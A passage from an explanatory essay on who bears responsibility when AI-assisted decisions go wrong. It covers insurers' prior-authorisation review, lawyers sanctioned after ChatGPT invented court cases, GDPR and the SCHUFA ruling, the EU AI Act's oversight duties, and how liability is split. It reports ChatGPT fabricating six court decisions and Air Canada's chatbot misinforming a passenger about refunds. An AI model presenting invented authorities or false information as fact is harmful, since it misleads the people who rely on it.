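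Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS shortly before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. Nobody appeals a wrongful approval, so the error can go unnoticed unless an auditor looks for it.

EFF doubts that human review will protect patients unless clinicians have time to evaluate each request and authority to overrule the AI, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. CMS could partly address this doubt by publishing how long clinicians spend on each denial and how often they reverse one.

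### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Lawyers face a much stricter rule than insurers' doctors. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A judge can punish the signer even if no one has proved harm, and the lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented six court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and in June 2023 the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI,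 but faulted them for not checking its output and for standing by the invented cases after others questioned them.

In a 2025 case against Walmart in Wyoming, eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. Within weeks of the filing, the judge fined the lawyer who had drafted it with AI $3,000 and two colleagues $1,000 each, because their signatures were on a document they hadn't read.

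Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contained just over 500 decisions by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total has probably passed 1,000 since then. Many involve people who represented themselves and had no law licence to lose, but enough involve lawyers that some judges have given up on fines. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar. Their firm had already warned its lawyers about AI. The judge reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer such cases.

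One explanation is that a fine costs less than checking. If checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, and one unchecked brief in 100 leads to a $5,000 fine, the lawyer saves $600 by risking an average of $50. To make checking worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed $60,000 or include something worth that much, such as a suspension. But many lawyers probably don't make this calculation. Schwartz told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent cases, and a penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know they are taking a risk.

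The rising count doesn't prove that personal liability has failed, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown quickly and nobody counts the invented cases they remove before filing. Invented citations are unusually easy to catch, since the opposing side has a strong reason to look them up, whereas a brief that leaves out its best argument would rarely lead to a sanction.

### When a decision counts as automated

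Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then the person can usually contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

An organisation might try to avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions by adding a person at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case, a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no way to get the score explained,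 because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could count as the decision even though a person signs it. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this idea to Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. California went in the same direction in September 2026, when it banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. How much the ban protects workers will depend on how much a manager must do before a court accepts that a person made the decision.

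Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't generally require anyone to review each decision, and it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

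The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most coding agents and contract-review tools fall outside the high-risk categories.

### Whom oversight rules protect

Ben Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people do badly. The rules then give false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a flawed system on the assumption that a person will catch its errors, and can blame that person when they don't.

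Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the system. The experiments on how many errors people miss support his first point. His second point is strongest where oversight replaces other safeguards. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy and risk management, so human oversight isn't the only protection there, although a company could still cite Article 14 to excuse a weak system.

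Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators still received much of the blame in early accounts.

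Prosecutors later faced a similar choice over an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They did not charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Some people who sign off on faulty work do deserve the blame, though. LoDuca could have looked up six cases in a few minutes. It is harder to blame an employee whose company tracks how many cases they clear each month, as Cigna did with its doctors. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same time, information and authority would have caught the error. If not, whoever set those conditions is at fault.

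### Making someone pay for a real check

Supporters of liability reply that Green's and Elish's objections apply to rules that require a person to be present, not to rules that make someone pay for the harm. A company that has to pay for its errors gains nothing from a reviewer who misses them, so it has a reason to give reviewers more time, measure how many errors they catch or buy a better agent. It might also replace the reviewers with an automated check if that catches more errors, so someone who wants to end routine human review could support strict liability too.

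This works only if the company actually pays. In the earlier example of when a review pays for itself, a $50 review prevented an average loss of $60. Suppose that loss falls on customers, and only 5 percent of them ever win compensation. Then

value of the review to the company = $60 × 0.05 = $3.

The review is still worth $60 to everyone combined, but the company has no financial reason to pay $50 for it. A court could correct this by awarding 20 times the harm in each successful case. Class actions, such as the one the Cigna plaintiffs want, come closer to the full amount by combining claims too small to pursue separately.

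The effect also depends on who has to pay.

| Who pays | What they can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | How carefully they read each case | Can't set their own workload or repair the agent, and can rarely pay for serious harm |
| The organisation using the agent | Time per case, choice of agent, which cases go to experts | May treat damages as a running cost if few victims claim |
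| The developer | Faults in the model, for every customer at once | Doesn't control how customers use it, and often limits its liability by contract |

The organisation using the agent usually seems the first that should answer for an unreviewed error, because it decides how much checking is done. Courts have been unsympathetic to attempts to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

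Reviewers should still answer for what they could control, or they would have little reason to read carefully. But if they carry most of the liability, an organisation can protect itself by hiring someone to sign off on the work. The case for making developers share liability is strongest when the same fault affects many customers, since no single customer can repair the model. A federal court in California has let job applicants pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened them for employers. A revised EU directive makes software developers liable for defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan.

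These arrangements don't work equally well in every profession. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licence, but most programmers don't have one, and software contracts often exclude much of the liability for faults. Peer reviewers are usually anonymous, so a paper's authors answer for its mistakes even if the reviewers never read it properly. In Utah's acne pilot, a clinician's name will appear on prescriptions that a physician may not have seen in advance. Holding that clinician legally responsible for a bad reaction would punish someone who had no chance to prevent it, and the company that chose to release the prescription unread would have less reason to change anything.
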